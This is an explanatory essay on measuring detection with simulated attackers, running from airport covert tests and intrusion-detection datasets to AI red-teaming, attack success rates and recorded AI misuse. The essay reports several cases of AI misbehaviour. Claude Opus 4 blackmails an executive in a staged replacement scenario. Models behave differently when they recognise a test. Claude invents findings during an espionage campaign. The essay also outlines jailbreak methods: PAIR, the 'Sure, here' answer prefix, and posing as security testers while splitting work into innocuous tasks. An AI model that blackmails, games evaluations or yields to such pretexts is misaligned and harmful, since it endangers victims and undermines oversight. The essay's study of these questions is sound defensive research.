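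In 2015 the TSA set up a new process for dealing with vulnerabilities. By September 2018, inspectors had submitted nine, three of which directly concerned checkpoints or checked luggage. GAO found that the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policy. Three had waited four to seven months for the TSA to decide which office should handle them. Officials blamed changes of leadership, and said that some solutions needed new technology and the cooperation of several offices.

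Covert tests led to some changes that travellers would notice. In early 2016, TSA analysts studied failed tests and saw that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of object. The agency then tried new rules, including one requiring passengers to take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and the TSA introduced the rules nationwide. This was a good use of simulated attackers because the agency needed to know which images confused screeners and whether the new rules helped, not how often terrorists carry such objects.

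The DHS inspector general found further deficiencies in screening in 2017. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* quotes a member of Congress who called the classified briefing on vulnerabilities disturbing and hoped the TSA would carry out eight recommendations. The results are secret, so the public can't tell whether detection rates had risen since 2015.

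### Artificial traffic and inserted insiders

Network defenders have tested their detectors in a similar way since the 1990s. An intrusion detection system is a program that monitors computers or network traffic and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. To test one, researchers need recordings in which they know which events belong to an attack. Real recordings rarely include that information and contain a lot of private data.

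MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore built an artificial network in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programs imitated the email, web browsing and file transfers of an air force base, and the researchers launched scripted attacks against some of the computers. A second round in 1999 included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The laboratory knew when each attack happened, so it could count each competing system's detections and false alarms on the same data. All the systems missed ten of the 58 types.

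The attacks would have worked against the target machines. In a detailed critique published in 2000, John McHugh was more troubled by the harmless traffic. He pointed out that the laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks are full of faulty programs and odd but innocent behaviour. If the artificial network had less of this, the measured false alarm rates were too low. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks resembled what a real site would face.

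In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found another flaw in the 1999 data. Every internet packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router it passes through. The attacks worked, but certain values of this counter appeared only in attack traffic because of how the laboratory had set up its machines. A detector could therefore score well by reading the counter, without learning anything about attacks.

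Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) write in *StealthCup* that newer benchmarks are also artificial, differ statistically from real traffic, and lack attackers who adapt.

Another DARPA programme used a real company's records to address the problem of harmless traffic. It aimed to catch insiders, employees who misuse their access, for example to steal documents. The database, which Ted Senator and colleagues described in 2013, covered about 5,500 employees and some 5.5 million actions a day. A red team invented stories about malicious employees and inserted matching actions into the records. The researchers who built the detectors did not know in advance what the red team had added.

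The best result was 0.979 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of harmless and malicious days follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless days would catch about 71% of malicious ones. It would also flag about 55 innocent employees every day if all 5,500 were at work. This estimate of the burden on investigators is more believable than one from an artificial network, because the employees' odd habits were real.

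The detection rate is less certain. The inserted insiders did what the red team thought malicious employees would do, and the designers of the detectors had probably read about the same famous cases. A real thief might already have legitimate reasons to open the files he steals, or might spread the theft over a year. The records could also have contained real culprits whom nobody knew about, and flagging one of them would have counted as a false alarm.

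### A contest for hackers who avoid detection

Professional red teams (AI companies later borrowed the term) are more inventive attackers than scripts, but they are expensive and rarely publish their results. In 2025, Kern and colleagues instead ran a competition, StealthCup, in which hackers broke into a test network and lost points whenever they triggered an alert.

Fifty-two people formed 12 teams, nine from security companies and three from academia. Each team attacked its own copy of a network with 13 servers, which combined an ordinary office system with the controls of a simulated water pump. The teams started from a computer already inside the office network. Their goals were to create an account with full administrator rights and to push the pump's controller into an unsafe state that would have caused a chemical spill. The researchers planted weaknesses based on surveys of real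 networks, and had experts from energy companies and security firms check that the set-up was realistic.

Serious alerts added more penalty points than minor ones, and the team with the lowest total won. Teams saw their alerts almost immediately and could restart with a clean score. The first restart carried no penalty, but each later one increased their penalties. A restart changed the usernames and passwords but left the weaknesses in place. The researchers switched off software that would have blocked attacks, so that competitors could operate freely, but the detectors still raised alerts that counted against them.

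Eight teams reached the office goal, and one reached the industrial goal without help. Four detection products, two free and two commercial, monitored the network in seven configurations. Of the 32 attack techniques the researchers examined, 11 triggered no alert in any configuration.

Before the contest, the researchers tried their planned attacks themselves and wrote detection rules for the two free products, which then caught every attack. Competitors' efforts to avoid detection probably explain much of the difference between that 100% and 21 out of 32, although the lists of attacks are not identical, so the two figures can't be compared directly. One commercial product detected a command when a team ran it one way but missed it when a team ran it through a different tool. Some competitors also set off alarms by opening decoy files in early attempts, and seem to have avoided those files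 later.

This learning was possible because competitors could see the alerts. Kern and colleagues argue that real attackers adapt too, but a real intruder seldom gets a copy of the defender's alerts within moments. The competitors also had only one day, with all recorded successes and reports falling within about six and a half hours, and people in a hurry are easier to detect. Seeing the alerts would lower the detection rate and hurrying would raise it, but the contest does not show which effect was larger.

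The prizes also affected how carefully people hid. The overall winners, who received four iPhones, were the only team to reach both goals unaided, but they concentrated on finishing the attack and came last for stealth in the office part of the contest.

The contest provides much less evidence about false alarms. Kern and colleagues report a "false-positive rate", by which they mean the share of alerts caused by harmless events, not the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. In the three teams' runs that they analysed in detail, harmless events caused between 68% and 95% of the alerts from Wazuh, one of the free products. They caused none of the alerts from one commercial product and between 22% and 33% of those from the other. The paper's summary gives a figure above 90% for both free products, but in the detailed results the figure for Suricata, the second free product, never exceeded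 14%.

These shares depend heavily on the number of harmless events, and the test network had no simulated employees. In an invented example, a product raises 40 alerts about an attack and 10 about harmless events in the test network, so 20% of its alerts are false alarms. In a company where thousands of people log in, forget passwords and install software, it might raise the same 40 alerts and 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of its alerts would then be false alarms, although it would be just as good at detecting the attack.

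The lack of users also excluded detectors that learn what is normal in a network and flag departures from it. Darktrace and ExtraHop, which sell such detectors, declined to take part because their products needed a network of about 500 devices to learn from.

### Comparison with Volt Typhoon

Unlike most tests with simulated attackers, StealthCup included a comparison with a real one. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, broke into the networks of American critical infrastructure, and in 2024 American agencies published a list of the techniques it had used. Kern and colleagues found that 28 of these techniques could be used in their test network and that competitors had used all 28. The teams described 19 in their reports, and the researchers found traces of the other nine in the recorded data.

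They concluded that the competitors behaved much like state hackers. The match shows that the test network allowed a wide range of realistic actions, and a scripted test with five or six attacks could not have produced such a match. But the 28 exclude about ten of Volt Typhoon's techniques that the test network could not support, such as breaking in through a system exposed to the internet. Many of the 28 are things that almost any intruder does, such as listing the users on a computer or logging in with a stolen password, so a criminal gang seeking a ransom would match much of the list too.

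A list of techniques also leaves out how often the attacker uses each one, and the detection rate depends on that mix, as in the earlier example of guns and liquid explosives. If two intruders use the same list of techniques, the one who relies mainly on a technique the detector usually misses will be much harder to catch. The agencies' advisory did not give the frequencies Kern and colleagues needed to weight their results, and the competitors' reports covered only the attempts they chose to submit.

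Timing can make the same technique look different to a detector. Many systems raise an alert when several suspicious events occur close together, such as five failed logins within ten minutes. A competitor with one afternoon may cross that limit, but an intruder who makes one attempt a week never will, even though an analyst would record the same technique for both. According to the American advisory, Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

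The competitors' aims differed too. The rules told them to create a new account in the company's network, and ten of their 14 reports describe doing so. Kern and colleagues do not list this technique for Volt Typhoon. A detector for new administrator accounts would have had many chances to catch the competitors, but it might never detect an intruder who wants to stay for years and already has a working stolen password.

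## AI red teams: who attacks and what they are told

When a company tests an AI model with a red team, the detector is the model itself, along with any filters the company has added. It has to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. The red-teamers try to get such requests past it, and each success is a missed detection. An attack success rate of 20% therefore means a detection rate of 80%, provided that all the requests were harmful and that someone judged the answers correctly.

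The attack success rate does not include false alarms, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have a rate of zero despite being useless.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In AI, the term now covers almost any structured search for flaws in a model, usually with the developer's cooperation.

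### From recruitment to a success rate

The organiser first chooses a model and the kinds of harm to look for, such as hate speech or help with a crime. It then recruits people, or sets up a program, to play the attackers and gives them written instructions. These may explain what counts as a success, suggest some methods, forbid others, and limit the time or the number of messages. The attackers send the model messages, called prompts, and often try again if the first attempt fails. The attacker, another person or a second AI model then judges which answers broke the rules.

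Finally, the organiser divides the number of successes by the total, which is usually the number of forbidden requests rather than the number of messages. If attackers get answers to 20 of 100 requests, the success rate is 20%. An attacker who needs 300 messages to get one answer may therefore still score a full success on that request.

Organisers give attackers very different instructions and amounts of time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and human attackers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some organisers defined each category of harm in detail, while others never told attackers what would count as harmful.

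### The people and programs that attack

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are the red teamers most like ordinary users. Anthropic hired hundreds of them, with no special knowledge required, for an exercise it described in 2022. It told them to make the AI "behave badly" and suggested topics, such as asking for instructions on how to rob a bank. Meta gave its crowdworkers the narrower task of getting a chatbot to use offensive language, and their own messages could not contain clearly offensive words or exceed 30 words. A real user trying to provoke a chatbot would not have these limits.

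Experts can ask harder questions and notice dangerous mistakes that a layperson would miss. In a healthcare exercise by Balazadeh and colleagues, experts worked in 12 groups of three to five people. But experts can overestimate the danger if they supply knowledge that a real attacker lacks, much like the TSA's "super terrorists".

Prize competitions attract people who are already good at breaking AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was involved in one with more than 1,000 competitors. They tried to make AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, break rules in five categories of behaviour. Prize money encourages persistence, but competitors do whatever the scoring rewards. In another competition, attacks that took too many turns of conversation earned no points, so competitors had little reason to try the slow approach that a patient attacker might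 prefer.

Automated attackers cost less than human ones and aren't affected by fatigue. In a widely used method called PAIR, one language model writes a prompt and sends it to the target. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 10, and the attacker uses the score to revise the prompt, for up to 20 attempts. Instructions for such programs often say that no ethical or legal rules apply, because the attacking model might otherwise refuse. Instructions for human attackers tend to list what they must not do.

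Some organisers look for attackers among the users of AI products. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One, who worked for an outsourcing firm, said the firm sought out "high-quality users" to act as potential attackers. Ren and colleagues describe these recruits as particularly aggressive. The firm put them among its professional red-teamers and gave them the job of causing disruption.

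These users may write more like real customers than a security engineer would. But the firm chose them for their aggression and told them to attack, so they are still simulated attackers. They probably don't represent ordinary users well, and nothing suggests that they share the aims of a fraudster or a terrorist. They seem more useful for finding unexpected ways to break a model than for estimating how often customers will break it.

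Employers can also limit what red-teamers find. One interviewee worked on a tool that writes comments under social media posts. Each member of his team monitored a set list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond those lists. Another said that his managers became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. A success rate from that exercise would partly depend on when the managers stopped it.

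Most AI red teams also don't imitate any particular kind of attacker. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams in computer security. They note that computer security teams, by contrast, often start by asking who would attack the system and how. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an attack or a scan of the whole system for weak points. A real attacker takes the easiest way in, which may be through ordinary software connected to the model.

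Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks on AI systems are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Copying real attackers would therefore not necessarily make the tests harder. A red team that uses an elaborate method may find a weakness that few people would exploit and miss a simple attack that many people would use.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues also tested how much instructions matter by giving one attacker different sets of instructions. They started with five real sets, all written for people.

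| Source of the instructions | Original attackers | Reward | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | Payment for the task | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Crowdworkers | Payment for the task | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a Korean university | People with experience of stereotypes in Korea | $38 | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Cybersecurity professionals | $2,000 for ten hours | 159 | No | No |
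| UK AISI | Competitors | Prize money | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The Gray Swan instructions are an odd choice because they came from an exercise in which professionals competed against an AI agent at attacking computer systems. Participants were told to look for serious security holes and avoid deleting data, with no mention of getting a chatbot to say anything.

The language model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each of the five sets for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 combinations. The harms were physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, which included copyright violations. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

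The same language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then played the attacker. It wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 sets and improved them using PAIR. The researchers sent the prompts to five models, including GLM-4.7-Flash, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 gave usable results, and the rest were lost to technical failures. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

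| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features made a statistically significant difference, though the result for definitions was borderline (p = 0.042). Instructions with examples produced about 50% more successes than those without, and instructions with definitions produced about 19% fewer. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to copy, while a formal definition may lead to more refusals.

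Medium-length instructions did worst. After a statistical adjustment for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, reversing the order in the table. The researchers think short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones help it build a convincing story. This is a reasonable guess, supported by a few example attacks but not tested.

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the harm. More detail lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The researchers suggest that naming something as dangerous as ricin triggers a well-guarded model's defences. Their results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, only partly fit this. Its rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to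 5.1% at the middle level of detail, where the instructions did not yet mention ricin, and was 5.3% when they did.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the total of 20,812 attacks suggests, because they depend on differences among only five original instruction texts. Anthropic's and AISI's instructions had examples, while Meta's and AISI's had definitions. The two comparisons therefore group the same five texts in the same way, except that Anthropic's and Meta's switch groups. If each text accounted for about the same number of usable attacks, the averages imply that Anthropic's instructions had a success rate about 13 percentage points higher than Meta's. Any difference between those two texts, such as Meta's advice to avoid blatant wording, could help explain both findings. The researchers acknowledge this kind of confounding.

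The researchers also concluded that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. A typical change of target multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. But the five targets were all models with publicly available weights, and attacks succeeded against them at fairly similar rates. When the researchers added an advanced commercial model, which they don't name, a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. The wording of the instructions is unlikely to hide the difference between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one.

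On the commercial model alone, length made no significant difference, but the other three features did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a commercial model as the attacker, it succeeded more often, and length and specificity still mattered. Examples and definitions had clear effects only when the analysis did not adjust for other differences among the five original texts.

The study's main limit is that no human made any of the attacks. Language models can react to meaningless formatting details, while a person might skim a long page of instructions, ask the organiser what a word means, or get bored and try something else. Orne's card experiments give some reason to expect that instructions affect people too, since a short recording changed how well the polygraph worked on volunteers. But nobody can infer from a language model whether examples would help human attackers or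 make them less inventive. The researchers say simulations can't replace studies with people.

### Success rates that don't measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates mean little. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. Nobody could conclude from these figures that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

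They say that for a fair comparison, the two success rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each test must measure it accurately. Researchers therefore need to specify which requests the attackers make, what counts as success, and what the attackers know and can do. Many studies leave some of this out.

The number of tries often causes confusion. A study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival against the same Llama 2 model. But it collected 392 answers to each request with its own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. The rival method got only one answer per request.

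Chouldechova and colleagues then showed how much an attacker can gain just by repeating a request. They sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without using a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), and collected 50 answers to each. With the model set to vary its answers widely, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but some of the jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the request.

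Two models with the same attack success rate on a single try can differ greatly when attackers persist. Suppose both answer 10% of requests on the first try, but one has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try, while the other always answers the same tenth of requests and never answers the rest. After 50 tries per request, the first will have answered more than 99% of the requests and the second still only 10%. Changing the settings that control randomness can therefore greatly increase the success rate after many tries while leaving the single-try rate almost unchanged.

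Some supposedly harmful requests are also harmless. The study of 17 jailbreaks included a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. It also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, which were classed as violating OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered the last two would have looked less safe than one that refused.

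Judges make mistakes too, and these may favour one model over another. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is:

measured success rate = *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Suppose two models each give in to half of all requests. For the first, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time about each.

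In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changing the judge reversed which of two models looked safer. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the attack success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### One model tested by two laboratories

An invented example shows how these differences combine. A model has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, and the tries are independent. Laboratory A sends it 100 harmful requests once each and judges every answer correctly. Laboratory B uses different requests, more tries and a less accurate judge. The table shows the effect of changing each of these alone, then all three together.

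| Test of the same model | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0.02 | 2% |
| 20 of the 100 requests are harmless, and the model answers them | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 | 22% |
| 50 tries per request | 1 − 0.98^50 | 64% |
| The judge counts 10% of refusals as successes | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 | 12% |
| Laboratory B, with all three changes | 0.20 + 0.80 × (1 − 0.882^50) | more than 99% |

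In the last row, 0.882 is the chance that the judge correctly records a failed try as a failure. If all 50 tries at a request fail, the judge will still almost certainly record at least one of them as a success.

Laboratory B should fix its judge and remove the harmless requests. Its rate would still be 64% because of the 50 tries. An attacker who asks once and gives up succeeds 2% of the time, while one who asks 50 times succeeds 64% of the time, so this difference is not an error by either laboratory. Which rate is closer to the real risk depends on how persistent genuine attackers are and how soon the company would notice them and block their accounts.

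### Models that recognise a staged attack

The target may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Airport screeners who recognised the testers' bag caught more of the testers. A model might refuse a request that looks staged but answer a more natural version from a real attacker, in which case the test would underestimate the risk. The test could also overestimate the risk if the model answers a request because it treats it as fictional and therefore harmless.

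Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. Newer models may well do better. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

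In the same year, Anthropic found signs that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. It staged a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since the statement and the decision could have had a common cause.

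A later Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed activity associated with recognising tests inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Both experiments looked for misconduct by the model itself, so they don't measure how much recognising a test changes its response to a person who asks for something harmful.

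A test result can mislead even if the model doesn't work out that it is being tested. In the attacks that Feffer and colleagues print as examples, the attacker repeatedly tells the target to begin its answer with "Sure, here". PAIR has been public since 2023, so a developer could train a model on attacks like these, and the model might learn to refuse requests that contain the phrase. PAIR's success rate against the model would fall, but a real attacker who left the phrase out would do as well as before. The packet counters in the artificial network traffic of 1999 were a similar giveaway.

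Organisers can check for this by mixing staged attacks with real conversations and asking a model to pick out the staged ones. If it can, they should rewrite the attacks until the model does no better than chance. A single question is easier to make realistic than an agent's task lasting several hours, which needs believable files, websites and colleagues. Needham and colleagues found that both people and models recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots.

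### Searching for weaknesses and measuring risk

Red-teaming works best as a search for weaknesses, because one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, as with the inspector's imitation bomb. The organiser still has to check that a dangerous answer is correct, because models sometimes produce confident but wrong answers, and an automated judge may count these as successes.

In the instruction study, different instructions led to different attacks, which gives organisers a practical reason to vary what they tell attackers. Rewriting a page of instructions also costs far less than hiring more people or building a better attacking program. When organisers are searching for weaknesses, it makes sense to combine several kinds of attacker and sets of instructions, and to let people follow up anything strange. They have to keep all of these the same if they want a measurement.

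The team with the keyword lists could go months without finding a problem while users ran into one the lists didn't cover. Even when a red team finds a weakness, the developer may be unable to remove it. Sinha and colleagues point out that many known weaknesses of AI models have no complete fix, so they recommend adding other safeguards around the model.

Success rates are still useful for narrow comparisons. A company that wants to know whether a new version is harder to attack than the last can send both the same requests, with the same instructions and number of tries, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version. It should include some attacks never used in training, because the new version may resist the old ones only because it has seen them before. Feffer and colleagues add that organisers should publish their instructions with the results, or at least describe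 them when the full text would help real attackers.

A success rate alone can't measure risk, because risk also depends on what genuine attackers ask for, how often they try, and whether the answers make them more dangerous. Records of misuse can partly show the first two, and uplift trials study the third. Even a success rate of one in five produces no forbidden answers if nobody tries, but a rate of one in 10,000 produces about 100 if people make a million attempts.

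## Red-team attacks compared with recorded misuse of AI

A red team can imitate real misusers only if someone has recorded what those misusers do. The companies that run AI models have the most detailed records, because they can read what their users type. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

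About 67% of the accounts had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop malware, and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Most used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The median account used 16 techniques.

Many published red-team exercises look quite different from this recorded misuse. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, for example, measured whether a chatbot would give a forbidden answer, whereas most of the banned hackers wanted working software. *Attack Atlas* (2024), which presents red-teamers' views, notes that most red-teaming reuses a limited set of harmful goals, often as few as 50, from one public collection. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) say such collections are full of openly criminal phrases that real attackers avoid, though they base this mainly on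 the test requests themselves.

### Who is missing from the records

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify it, so people who did little before the company stopped them are probably underrepresented. The sample also excludes misusers whom Anthropic never noticed and those who used another company's model or ran one on their own computers.

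The records also change when detection changes. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They think misusers are turning to more dangerous activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

A red team should be careful about copying these records because, as with confessions in polygraph research, they can over-represent the cases that the detector handles well. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. Half write malware, and the company catches 80% of them. The other half gather information about victims, and the company catches 10% of them. It bans 450 accounts, of which 400, or 89%, belong to malware writers. A red team that copied this mix would measure a detection rate of 72%, although the company catches only 45% of misusers.

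Companies' published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations and other misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its 2025 report with the same title described a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. These cases give red teams ideas for what to try, but they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

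Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. They can include cases that a company would rather not publicise, but they miss attacks that no journalist hears about, including most failed ones.

### Shared jailbreaks and ordinary conversations

Researchers outside the companies have collected jailbreaks that people share online. *Do Anything Now* (2023) drew on Reddit, the messaging platform Discord, websites and public datasets, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) assembled 448 jailbreak prompts from similar sources. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted for those that worked.

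The people who wrote these prompts had no instructions from a tester, but they may not all have been genuine attackers, since some probably wanted to entertain themselves or show off. The prompts on JailbreakChat were also general-purpose, and users had to add their own harmful request, so the collection shows how people got round a model's refusals but not what they wanted from it. A criminal who depends on a jailbreak also has good reason not to post it where the developer can read it.

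Logs of ordinary conversations include people who never share their methods. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines 2.2 million conversations from six collections. About two million came from the general public and 78,000 from red-teaming events at two successive DEF CON hacker conferences, so the study comes close to comparing simulated attacks with real ones.

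Creo and colleagues measured features such as the text's length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. They compared the collections with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. In 94% of the comparisons, the difference was negligible or small. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON events. For length, the delta had an absolute value of 0.45, which means that a random conversation from one event would be longer than one from the other about 72% of the time. Red-teamers at one event therefore differed more from those at the other than from the public, at least in how they wrote.

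This doesn't show that red-teamers attempt what misusers attempt. Creo and colleagues used a program that scores text for toxicity, and counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages were toxic, whatever the user intended. An angry insult could therefore count as an attempt, and a polite request for help with a poison could count as normal. In a sample they read from DEF CON and a site for sharing conversations, most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Their measures also describe a message's style rather than its purpose, and a request for a birthday poem can have the same length and vocabulary as a request for a fraudulent email.

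A more direct comparison would test whether a model can distinguish red-team prompts from prompts sent by banned accounts. The developers hold the banned accounts' prompts, so they would have to run this study themselves or give outsiders access. The study would still leave out misusers who have not been caught.

### A spy operation that posed as a security test

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

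The attackers wanted intelligence. They chose the targets and had Claude Code look for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by its intelligence value. They stepped in mainly to approve important decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness or which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the attackers lied. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself.

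Real attackers got past the model by posing as security testers. The lie was plausible because companies do pay security firms to break into their networks, and the group mostly used the same free tools as those firms. A model can't check from the messages alone whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. If it refused every such request, it would also refuse honest testers. Anthropic now asks defenders who need help with the riskier tasks to join a verification programme, so that whether to help depends less on how a request is worded.

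The pretext worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and alerted the victims.

An attack success rate based on separate requests would therefore have had little bearing on this case. A judge who saw only one of the small tasks might have called it harmless and not counted Claude's help as a failure. Anthropic caught the group by monitoring accounts over time, which tests of separate requests do not cover. To test that monitoring, a red team would have to run a long campaign under a believable cover story, without warning the people who monitor the accounts. The test should also include slow attackers, because GTG-1002's speed may have made the group unusually easy to notice.

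Anthropic is the only source for most of this account. Its report contains no network addresses or samples of malicious code that other investigators could check, and some security researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the company claimed. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Claude's share of the useful work may therefore have been smaller than its share of the activity.

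Red teams had already tried parts of this approach. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the attackers' conversations with the model used impersonation or a fictional scenario. In August 2025, New York University announced research showing that language models could carry out complete ransomware attacks on their own (listed as further reading in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*). Neither exercise appears to have tested whether a model's developer would notice a long campaign by a customer with a false identity.

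Copying GTG-1002's techniques one by one would not reproduce the campaign either. Guru and colleagues gave the group the highest possible risk score, 100, but counted only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts they rated as low risk had used. They attribute the high score to the software the group built around Claude, which linked the stages of an attack with little human help.

Testers who don't know how real attackers behave can instead make the red team's task easier than a real attacker's. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends that red-teamers have at least as much access to the model and information about its safeguards as a novice misuser would. They may also pick the easiest harmful requests from a list, whereas a real misuser needs answers to particular ones. If the red-teamers still fail, novices with fewer advantages will probably fail too.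 This method gives a cautious estimate without closely imitating real attackers, but only if the red-teamers are as skilled and persistent as the people they represent. It was not designed for attackers like GTG-1002, who are not novices.

### Public bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company offers outsiders money for reporting weaknesses in its products. Participants volunteer, choose their own methods, and may care about money or reputation much as criminals do. But the company has invited them, and it pays them to report weaknesses rather than exploit them.

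A bounty is likely to attract more varied attackers than a hired team, but it leaves out people who expect to earn more by keeping a weakness secret. A gang that could extort a million dollars with a jailbreak is unlikely to report it for a few thousand. A company also can't calculate a detection rate from a bounty unless it records failed attempts, because most people report only what worked, so ten reports could come from 20 attempts or 20,000.

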